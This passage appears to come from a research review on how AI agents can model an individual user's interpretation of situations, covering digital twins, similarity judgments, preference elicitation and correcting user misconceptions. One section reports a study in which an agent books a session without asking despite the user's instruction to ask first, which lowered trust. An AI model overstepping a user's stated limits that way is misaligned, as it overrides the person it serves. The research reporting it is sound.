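Evidence about social situations is rarer and usually comes from ratings. PsyPost reports a study in which GPT-4V rated the social features of short video clips, such as whether an interaction was playful. Researchers used these ratings to map which brain areas responded to which features in 97 people who watched the clips. The maps correlated at 0.95 with maps based on human ratings. GPT-4V evidently recognised much of what viewers saw, but the study didn't test whether it would group the scenes as viewers would. Situation profiles, such as those based on DIAMONDS,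 could provide vectors for that test.

Most studies also combine the answers of many people. Suppose half of a group sorts the four invitations by obligation, as Ana does, and the other half sorts them by activity. In the average matrix, the dinner is equally close to the recital and to the pizza evening, although nobody in the group sorted them that way. If an agent matched the average perfectly, its matrix would have a correlation of only 0.5 with Ana's.

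The noise ceiling has the same limitation. Avitan and Golan estimate it at 67.8% by predicting each person's choice from the most common choice of 29 others. The remaining 32.2% includes both careless answers and real differences between people. A model at the ceiling predicts what most people would say as well as possible, but it could still be wrong about a user whenever that user sees things differently. Testing how well a model predicts an individual user requires repeated answers from that user.

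A match with the average may also be unsurprising. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that separately trained AI systems organise the world in similar ways. They caution that this shared structure may come from the methods that produce the vectors, or from the human conditions in which all the data originate. A model that has read text by millions of people could plausibly learn their common categories without learning how any one person's categories differ.

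### Does better alignment improve behaviour?

Similarity judgments help predict how people categorise things. Sanders and colleagues used similarity maps of the rocks to predict how people learning geology categories would classify 120 of the images. The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted this better than a map based on people's own similarity ratings, probably because the human ratings were sparse and noisy, while the models had rated every pair.

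That result concerns predictions of human behaviour, not how well the models behave. On the second question, Studdiford and colleagues cite research in which models closer to people learned better from a few examples, coped better with unfamiliar data and with inputs designed to fool them, and made more human-like mistakes. Born and colleagues likewise cite work in which training image models to match human similarity judgments improved their learning from few examples and their detection of anomalies. Much of this research is about recognising images, so it may not apply to an agent that answers mail.

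There is also a plausible reason why alignment should help an agent learn what its user values. Suppose Ana corrects her agent for declining the retirement dinner, and the agent applies the lesson to each other invitation with a strength of exp(−d/2), where d is the difference between that invitation and the dinner in the table of ratings. With Ana's ratings, the strength is 0.37 for the recital and 0.02 for the pizza evening. With the agent's own ratings, it is 0.02 for the recital and 0.61 for the pizza evening, so the agent would mainly learn to accept pizza evenings.

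The maze simulations by Rane and colleagues are some evidence for this, because accounting for a walker's construal helped the model infer the right goal. However, the study did not measure representational alignment.

A high alignment score doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Studdiford and colleagues found notably high alignment for FastText, a much smaller and older system that gives each word one fixed vector and cannot carry out tasks. Several open models also scored higher than GPT-5.4, although they did much worse on a standard test of reasoning. Similarly, an agent asked which invitations are alike could group them as Ana does, but not use that grouping when it writes a reply.

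## Measuring one person's interpretation

A model can agree with the majority on every question and still describe nobody. Suppose three people say whether they could decently miss three events:

| Event | Ana | Lena | Omar | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement dinner | No | No | Yes | No |
| Birthday drinks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Charity quiz | No | Yes | No | No |

A model that always gives the majority answer is right in six of the nine cases, but it treats every event as compulsory, although each person thinks they can skip one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises a similar concern about training models on preferences pooled from many people, because averaging different attitudes to risk or privacy imposes one set of values on everyone.

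### Variants of ordinary concepts

People differ even about what common words mean. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged US politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, each question twice, and the two answers matched 88% of the time.

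The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical model that is weighted toward fewer groups and allows for this inconsistency. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept.

To estimate how many variants the sample had missed, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If many variants turn up only once, others probably exist. A simple version of the method squares the number of variants that only one participant holds, then divides by twice the number that exactly two hold. With four variants of the first kind and two of the second, the estimate is 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 unseen variants. They conclude that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns.

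In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the number of variants was similar. For example, most people agreed that seals are slippery but disagreed about whether they are graceful.

Participants in the first experiment also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. They typically guessed about two thirds, whether the true figure was near zero or 80%. This is a problem for agents, because people rarely explain what they think everyone already sees. Ana probably wouldn't think to tell her agent that a former supervisor's retirement dinner is an obligation.

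Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62%, and take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But when a question has only two options, random pairs agree at least about half the time however the group divides, so 33% can't be a simple rate of agreement. Participants also answered the repeated questions in the same session, so the 88% doesn't show that someone's concept of a finch will be the same next month.

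### The noise ceiling

A fair test compares a model's score with the noise ceiling, which for individual people researchers usually estimate by asking the same questions twice.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard US survey of attitudes and behaviour, the model gave the person's answer 68.85% of the time. The participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time two weeks later, so the model matched their answers about 85% as often as they did themselves.

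A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same measure. The interviews closed (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 48% of the gap between that score and people's own consistency. The paper's April 2026 revision, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, reports 0.83 for interviews and 0.74 for demographics, so the interviews close only 35% of the gap.

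A person's consistency only approximates the best accuracy a model could reach. Suppose someone says yes to a question nine times out of ten, independently each time. Two of their answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time. A model with 72% accuracy would score 88% as high as this person's consistency, but only 80% as high as the true ceiling. Remembering earlier answers can have the opposite effect by making people look more consistent than they are.

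### Digital twins in 19 new studies

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that simulates a particular person from a large record of their answers. Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset for building such twins, with more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that twins built from it had an accuracy of 71.7% in an early test, or about 87.7% of people's consistency with their own answers.

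*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with the same people, on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing news. The researchers pre-registered the studies, publicly fixing the plans and outcome measures in advance. In all, 1,784 people took part, and each person's twin answered the same questions.

The researchers compared people's answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's answer, divided by the range of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers.

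| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Digital twin with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins beat random answers by 0.119, but a model given no information about the person achieved 88% of that improvement. The twins' accuracy did not differ statistically significantly from the demographic model's. The correlation improved more clearly, but at 0.197 it was still low.

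Accuracy and correlation can even point in opposite directions. Suppose three people rate how rude it would be to miss the retirement dinner, from 1 to 7:

| Person | Own rating | Generic prediction | Twin's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Lena | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Omar | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The generic predictions have an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the twins, whose ratings are all a point too high. But a constant error doesn't affect correlation, and the twins put the three people in the right order, so their correlation is 1. The generic predictions don't distinguish between the three people.

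An agent sometimes needs both the order and the level of the ratings. If it checks with its user before refusing anything rated 6 or more, the twin's prediction makes it check with Lena when it doesn't need to. The generic prediction stops it from checking with Ana, who would have wanted it to.

### Why earlier results looked better

The twins were at least as accurate in the new studies as in the early test, though the questions were different. The early test had no demographic baseline, so it couldn't show how little the 500 answers added beyond demographics. Park and colleagues included a demographic baseline, but they calculated correlations for each person across questions, while Peng and colleagues calculated them for each question across people.

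Correlations across questions are easier to raise. Nearly everyone would mind missing a close friend's wedding more than missing a pizza evening, so a model that predicts this gets a high correlation for almost any user. But an agent that serves one person needs to compare situations for that person. It has to identify which of Ana's invitations matter most to her, not whether she cares more than Omar does. A suitable measure would compare situations within each person after subtracting each situation's average rating, much as Rentzsch and colleagues removed the average profile when they compared couples.

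The earlier studies also used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been described in a language model's training data. Peng and colleagues' twins reproduced people's tendency to accept a default option in a classic experiment, but not in a newly designed one.

The twins also relied heavily on stereotypes. On average, their answers differed by 13.2% of the scale from the demographic model's and by 25.2% from the real person's. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes this as answering like an average woman instead of an individual woman.

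### What the twins show about construal

Most of the 164 outcomes depend on both construal and preference. Whether someone would share an article, for instance, depends on how they read it and what they hope to achieve by sharing it. If a twin predicts the wrong answer, the study can't show whether the error came from the construal or the preference.

A few outcomes are closer to appraisals, such as how intrusive people find targeted advertising. In one study, people rated how much they felt a lack of control. Predictions from demographics correlated with these ratings at 0.105, and predictions from the full record at 0.555, so the record can help a great deal with some judgments. But Peng and colleagues chose this example because the contrast was unusually sharp. Across all the outcomes, twins did relatively well on social subjects such as conflict but worse when one answer was more socially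 acceptable than another, which is discouraging for predicting what a user finds rude.

The record may also contain the wrong kind of information. It has 279 answers about personality, 85 from tests of cognitive ability and 34 about economic preferences, but little about how the person interprets particular events. To find out how informative such a record can be, the researchers gave it to a conventional machine-learning method trained on other participants' answers to the same question. Even with answers from 650 people, the correlation stayed below 0.29.

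A stronger language model with the same record might therefore not do much better. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1, the study's main model, though stronger models have appeared since. The study doesn't test whether a record of how users saw past situations would help more.

### Autobiographies and held-out situations

Gulaya's *Beyond Recall* addresses interpretation more directly. It defines representational accuracy as how well a system's model of a person captures the way that person turns facts and experiences into judgments, decisions and reactions. Gulaya has an interest in the result as the founder of Base Layer, which develops the method the paper tests.

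The study uses 14 autobiographies, including those of Saint Augustine and the Yankton Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša. Gulaya split each book in half. Language models used one half to write a "behavioral specification", a document of about 5,000 words on the person's recurring patterns of reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted how the person would respond to situations from the other half, which it had not seen. Five language models, including Haiku, compared each prediction with the original passage and scored it from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (a correct prediction of the specific outcome).

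For the nine people Haiku knew least about, the specification alone raised the average score by 0.68 points over having no information. Half of the autobiography raised it by 0.91 points but was about 25 times as long as the specification. The specification is therefore an efficient summary, though not a better guide than the text it came from.

Only part of the improvement comes from knowing the individual. A person's own specification raised scores by 0.35, while a randomly assigned one from someone else raised them by 0.15. Haiku also hedged or refused far less often, in 41.2% of responses without information and 0.4% with the specification and a list of facts. Since a refusal scores 1 and a wrong prediction scores 2, it could gain a point just by guessing.

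Gulaya also added the specification to facts retrieved by commercial memory systems. One question was about the Japanese writer Fukuzawa Yukichi's attitude to visiting friends whose households had questionable reputations. Haiku inferred from the facts retrieved by one system, Supermemory, that he would be cautious, and scored 2.0. When Haiku also had the specification, which described a man who conformed outwardly but kept his own convictions, it correctly predicted that he would visit without hesitation, and scored 4.2.

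The specification lowered scores when the facts already contained the answer. Haiku scored 4.2 from the retrieved facts alone when asked how the Chinese-American author Yung Wing explained technical matters to non-specialists. With the specification, it wrote about "strategic reframing", although Yung had only listed the machines a workshop needs, and its score fell to 1.8. Across 546 questions with Supermemory, the specification raised 57 scores by at least a point and lowered 53 by at least a point.

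Gulaya concludes that the specification helps with questions that need interpretation and can interfere with those that need recall. The examples fit this explanation, but Gulaya did not count how often each pattern occurs or design the questions to separate the two kinds, and no human checked the scores.

The method also predicts responses, so it too combines construal with preference. Haiku might predict Fukuzawa's response correctly by modeling how he saw such households, or by modeling that he put friendship above reputation. The writers are all dead, so nobody can ask them. Gulaya leaves open whether better predictions would make an agent act as its user wants.

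### A direct test

*Taking a SEAT* (2025) comes closer to testing interpretation. It gives a language model a person's past annotations of the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of texts, and asks which human values that person would see in a new text. The model predicts how the person interprets a text instead of what they choose, but no agent acts on the prediction. A brief search found no published study that measures a person's construals and preferences separately and then tests how much each contributes to an agent's actions.

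Such a study could collect four kinds of data from real users:

1. Participants read messages from their own mail, along with some that everyone receives, and choose what an agent should do about each.
2. On another day, they write down what they noticed in each message, before any question draws their attention to a detail. They then sort the messages into groups, or answer odd-one-out questions, and rate how costly, rude or risky each possible reply would be. They could also give DIAMONDS ratings.
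3. They rank outcomes with fixed descriptions, such as "keeping an obligation" and "having a free evening". This measures their preferences without asking them to interpret a message.
4. Two weeks later, they repeat part of each task, so that researchers can estimate a noise ceiling for each measure.

The person should make the choices and the ratings on different days, because someone who has just declined an invitation may justify the decision by rating the invitation as less important.

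A model would see most of one person's data and predict the rest. Its predictions should beat those of a model with no personal data, a model with only demographics, and a model with another participant's data. They should also beat the average answer to each question. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) includes average-answer baselines, with and without demographics. Researchers could then report how much the model closes the gap between the best baseline and the noise ceiling.

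To test whether construal affects the agent's actions, researchers would give every version of the agent the user's own ranking of outcomes, which holds preference accuracy fixed. The versions would differ only in whose reading of the message they used: the agent's own, the average participant's, a randomly chosen participant's or the user's. Researchers would then compare each version's actions with the choices the user had already made.

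If the user's reading produced more correct actions than the average reading, individual construal would matter in addition to preferences. If the average reading worked just as well, the agent would need a good general understanding of situations, but not a model of how this user sees them.

The description of the user's reading must not reveal the user's decision. "I can't miss this" almost states the decision, while "I owe this person a lot" still requires the agent to infer it. Testing with users' own readings shows the most an agent could gain. To measure the gain in practice, the study should also test readings that a model predicts for new messages.

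A cheaper study could observe existing agents and fit an equation:

right action = a + b × preference accuracy + c × construal accuracy

A positive c would mean that agents with better construals act correctly more often at the same level of preference accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because more capable models tend to be better at everything, so they might predict construals well but act correctly for some other reason.

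Either study would need a lot of data. If the decisions were independent, the experiment would need roughly 1,250 of them for each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct actions from 70% to 75%. It would probably need more, since one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

Many messages would also be uninformative because almost everyone reads them the same way. Researchers could focus on messages that people with the same ranking categorise differently. They would then have to measure how common these are in ordinary mail, because even a large improvement on a rare kind of message would make little difference to most users.

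## Ways to give agents a better model of the user's view

Even without such a study, researchers have tried to improve agents in several ways. Some prompt a model to use only suitable preferences. Others infer what a person noticed as well as what they wanted, or write a profile of how the person interprets events. Others ask people which things are alike, learn from people's choices instead of their instructions, or teach people about their options. Still others store the user's reading of a situation separately from the facts.

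### Learning from similarity queries

A robot carrying a mug to the table needs to know which aspects of its movement matter to its owner. The owner may want it to avoid the laptop if the mug is full, or to carry a favourite mug low in case it falls. These preferences change from day to day, but the features behind them, such as the distance to the laptop and the height above the table, stay the same. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) teach a robot the features before it learns preferences, by asking people which movements are alike.

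The questions are odd-one-out tasks with three movements. The program represents each movement as a vector, and d measures how far apart two vectors are. If the person pairs A with B and leaves out C, the training penalty is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0)

plus the same expression with A and B swapped. The margin α is how much closer A should be to B than to C. Suppose A and B take different routes but both avoid the laptop, while C takes nearly the same route as A but passes over the laptop. If d(A, B) is 4, d(A, C) is 1, d(B, C) is 6 and α is 1, the first expression comes to 4 and the swapped one to 0, so the penalty is 4. To bring it down to zero, the program has to give more weight to the laptop and less to the route.

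The robot learns preferences only after it has learned features. It shows a user two movements at a time, asks which is better, and fits a reward function to those features.

A robot could instead learn the features and the preferences together, from preference questions alone. But a user whose mug is empty today may not care about the laptop. If none of the user's choices depend on the laptop, the robot might never learn that feature and would be unprepared for a full mug tomorrow. An answer to a similarity question can reveal the feature even when the user's current preference doesn't depend on it.

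Bobu and colleagues compared the approaches in two simulated environments, a small grid and a robot arm at a table. When each approach had 1,000 answers, features from similarity queries led to better predictions of new preferences in both environments. With only 100 answers, these features had no clear advantage for the arm, where the program had to find four features in 2,037 numbers. Networks that started from random numbers often did better than those first trained on preference questions, possibly because the latter had picked up misleading patterns.

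Ten people then each answered 100 similarity queries about the arm. Features learned from their combined answers improved predictions of their preferences, and also improved predictions for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out. But this study compared the method only with random features, which had been the strongest practical alternative in the simulations.

The researchers also told participants in advance which two features mattered, and they admit that this nearly created the view they were trying to measure. Some participants struggled when movements differed in both features. They may have judged similarity by the feature they cared about more, in which case their answers also reflected their preferences.

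Hundreds of questions are a lot to ask one user. If several people's answers are combined, each person can answer fewer questions, but the result favours features that several of them notice over those that only one does.

### Stating or showing

Users can also tell an agent what they want, or make some choices and let it work out the rest. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two with 267 American adults. Each participant chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them, and later made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the new choices from different kinds of information:

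| Information about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |

As few as two of a user's earlier choices could work as well as the user's written instructions, as long as they weren't choices almost everyone would make the same way. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546. The researchers attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words.

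The difference was larger for people whose choices did not fit the standard theory of rational choice. For example, someone might choose a guaranteed prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but choose a 20% chance of the larger prize over a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second choice divides both chances by four, so under the theory the person should still prefer the smaller prize. Participants who never reversed a preference like this did about equally well with either method.

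Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. When participants had to pick one method, 56% of those for whom the method mattered picked the one that worked better for them, which is not significantly better than guessing.

An agent with both kinds of information also has to decide which to trust. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

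An everyday choice is harder to learn from than a lottery choice, where the stated prizes and odds leave little room for interpretation. If Ana skips a pizza evening, her agent can't tell whether she would also skip the retirement dinner. It would learn more from a written instruction such as "I don't miss farewells for people who helped me". The three-point advantage of choices might therefore disappear or reverse in situations that people see differently.

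### Helping users form a view

Neither approach works well if the user has no preference yet. CoPref, a model of users from *Beyond expert users*, uses a division from economics that sorts product features into three kinds by what a person needs to form a preference.

| Kind of feature | Example for hiking boots | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | Ask a question |
| Experience | How the boot looks when worn | Show examples |
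| Credence | Depth of the tread | Explain why it matters |

A simulated CoPref user starts with preferences about a few search features and acquires others only when the agent takes the right kind of action. If the agent asks how deep a shoe's tread should be, a first-time buyer can't answer, and asking again won't help. The buyer first needs to know that tread depth affects which ground is safe to walk on.

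In a test with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater, nobody could answer questions about all ten features without help. Participants could state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

The CoShop benchmark has agents recommend clothes, films and books to 300 simulated users, each based on a real customer. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the user picks the item the real customer bought or rated highly.

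None of the five models tested exceeded 56% accuracy, which GPT-5.2 reached for clothes. GPT-4.1-mini had the best scores for films (46%) and books (20%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 27.6% after a conversation but 94.3% when it received all the preferences in advance, so the models could search well enough.

To see how much the kind of feature mattered, the researchers also let users answer questions about every feature. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with these users, compared with 27.7% with ordinary CoPref users. Although the agents' instructions summarised the three kinds of features, the typical conversation contained no technical explanations. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm something they had already said.

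Agents showed examples but often described them only by features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these with complete descriptions, GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. This suggests agents could help more by telling users about features they haven't thought of.

However, CoShop probably exaggerates how often questions fail. It assigns features to the three kinds by comparing each customer's purchases with the whole catalogue rather than by asking anyone, so every simulated reader needs an explanation before forming a preference about a book's author, and every simulated clothes shopper needs to see examples before forming a preference about sequins. In other ways the simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones, because they need only one suitable example or explanation per feature and never change their minds.

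### Separating the scene from its meaning

Several proposals from 2026 have agents record what is happening separately from what it means to the user. Jung and colleagues distinguish the observable scene from its context, and derive five design principles from this distinction. One is that an agent should match its help to the level of what the user is doing, and not suggest a new long-term goal to someone in the middle of a simple task. They have not tested the model or the principles.

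*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents separate observed facts, such as a user's explicit permission, from inferred states, such as the user's attention. The paper tests whole agents without testing this separation on its own, so its results can't show whether the separation helps.

A study of 30 people shows how a misreading can damage a user's trust. In one story, a user tells an agent always to ask before it books a review session for a language class. On the fourth day, the agent books one without asking. The booking is correct and causes no conflict. Across such stories, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale after an agent overstepped in this way, and rose by only 1.27 when it behaved properly again.

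Other researchers have tested their models by predicting behaviour. *SERUM* (2026) builds one model of a person's actions and another of their intentions from first-person videos, then uses the first 60% of each video to predict actions in the rest. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) simulates a computer user with a program that first picks out the parts of the screen the user would notice. The program combines these with the user's memories to form a "situation model", and bases its decisions on that model instead of the full screen. In one demonstration, the researchers altered the colours to imitate colour blindness. The simulated user could no longer tell green items from red ones, so it clicked a button to show text labels.

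The COGENT program predicted 59.8% of 1,208 recorded human actions exactly. The same language model scored 53.7% when the researchers only told it to act like a user. But giving the program access to the full screen made no detectable difference, so the improvement may have come from other parts of the design. In a second test, the order of its actions was no closer to people's than that of a simpler program that used a similar amount of computing. Its simulated feelings also did not reliably predict behaviour. For example, people switched less between mouse and keyboard under time pressure, but the simulated user did not.

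*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an explicit model of the user's view improves help. It tested models on 390 scenarios in which the user has a mistaken belief. In one, a programmer sees an error message, concludes that a software package is missing, and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already there, but the program is running in an environment that doesn't use it. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions scored 13 points higher on average when the prompt told it to infer the user's belief and background and use them in its solution than when the prompt only asked for help.

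Language models wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, although human experts mostly agreed with the grades. Since every scenario contains a mistaken belief, a prompt that asks about the user's beliefs also hints at where the problem is. The prompt might help less with ordinary requests, most of which may need no correction.

### Trusting an agent too much

Users could check an agent's model of them, but they may be too easily satisfied. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in Britain helped design agents to represent them in decisions about household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, each participant corrected the description, compared their agent's answers with their own in three scenarios, and helped refine the agent where the answers differed.

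Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. The participants and their agents then answered questions about new scenarios, but the participants did not see how the answers compared. The agents' answers ranged from almost complete agreement with their participants to almost complete disagreement. The agents' answers were also more alike than the participants' answers, and were never neutral.

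One scenario was a plan to slow the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever a participant and their agent took opposite sides, the participant opposed the plan and the agent supported it. Participants worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents focused on the benefits to the electricity grid. The interviews hadn't covered electric cars, so the agents had to guess what participants would consider important.

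Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine". Participants had mostly seen answers that were good or that they had helped to fix, and people tend to value things they helped make. People also tend to accept general descriptions as personal ones. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, which improves agreement without making the agent more accurate about their original view.

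The sample is small, and people's opinions on unfamiliar subjects can change between surveys, so some of the disagreement may not be due to the agents. Still, the study is a reason to test an agent on situations its user hasn't helped it practise. Fell also suggests limiting agents to the kinds of action where tests have shown good agreement, or presenting them as well-informed advisers instead of copies of the user.

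People may also fail to object when an agent influences them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked options with advice from an AI. When the advice used their personal context, their rankings moved closer to the AI's and they felt more influenced, but their other ratings of the AI did not detectably change. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent has followed the user's view instead of changing it.

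### The data such models need

Information about how someone sees a situation is often private. Fell designed the survey to avoid sensitive data, but participants volunteered details of their health, their politics and, in some cases, past homelessness. They had good reasons for sharing this. One pointed out that an agent might advise turning the heating down if it hadn't been told about a health problem.

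Such notes can also involve other people. To predict how Omar will respond to a loan request, an agent might record that he considers a friend unreliable. The friend has not agreed to the agent keeping this record, and revealing it in a message could do more damage than revealing Omar's taste in restaurants.

Old notes can also mislead an agent. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) describes a traveller whose company payment account has stopped working and who tells an agent to use a personal card "this time". If the agent keeps suggesting that card and the traveller keeps accepting for convenience, the exception becomes a habit. Long and Chilton propose that the agent ask whether to switch back once the company account works again, and that it say when a preference applies to only one booking. These proposals are untested, but deleting such notes after the booking would also leave the agent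 with less information it could leak.

### When to correct the user's view

Sometimes an agent should change the user's view instead of copying it. Suppose an inexperienced cook is about to boil an egg in the microwave, without realising that it may explode. An agent that plans with the cook's construal would help start the microwave. One that says only "use a pot" would prevent this accident, but the cook might later microwave another sealed container.

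Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, built a system called SENSEI to find and correct the misunderstanding itself. It starts with an expert's knowledge of a task, divided into separate pieces, such as what each object is and which actions are dangerous. By comparing the user's plan with an expert's, it infers which pieces the user has wrong and what the user believes instead; for example, the user may have confused sugar with salt. The researchers trained it on simulated users with one misconception each, but it could also identify several at once. In a study with 20 people, it corrected 90% of their misconceptions.

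SENSEI needs a reliable expert, and it treats every difference from the expert as an error. This works better for beliefs about microwaves than for beliefs about obligations, such as those around a retirement dinner. If the expert were an etiquette book that called such dinners optional, the system would try to talk Ana out of her sense of obligation.

Users often hold mistaken views in some kinds of work. Ruan and colleagues examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. More often, they followed the instruction literally or just asked for clarification.

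*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) argues that correcting people can be a way of respecting their choices, because misinformed people may act against their own goals. Telling Alice about the unlocked buildings, for instance, would leave her free to choose either the bakery or the fast-food restaurant.

An agent that corrected every mistake would be exhausting, though. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a false belief unless the belief prevents someone from completing a task. If David wrongly thinks an apple is on the table, the robot does nothing until he goes looking for it, then brings him the apple from the refrigerator.

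This rule works for apples but is too narrow to cover dangers. The cook's false belief doesn't stop him or her from putting the egg in the microwave, and a driver who overlooks ice may have no trouble until the car slides. An agent should therefore also speak up when a mistake is likely to cause serious harm, even if the user's plan seems to be going well.

The agent also has to distinguish a user's factual mistake from a judgment it doesn't share. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), people who read an assistant's reasons for speaking or staying silent could understand how it had interpreted a moment and still disagree with what it did. Ana's agent could tell her that her supervisor has invited 200 people to the retirement dinner, which might make her feel less obliged to go. If she still feels obliged, the agent should accept the invitation.
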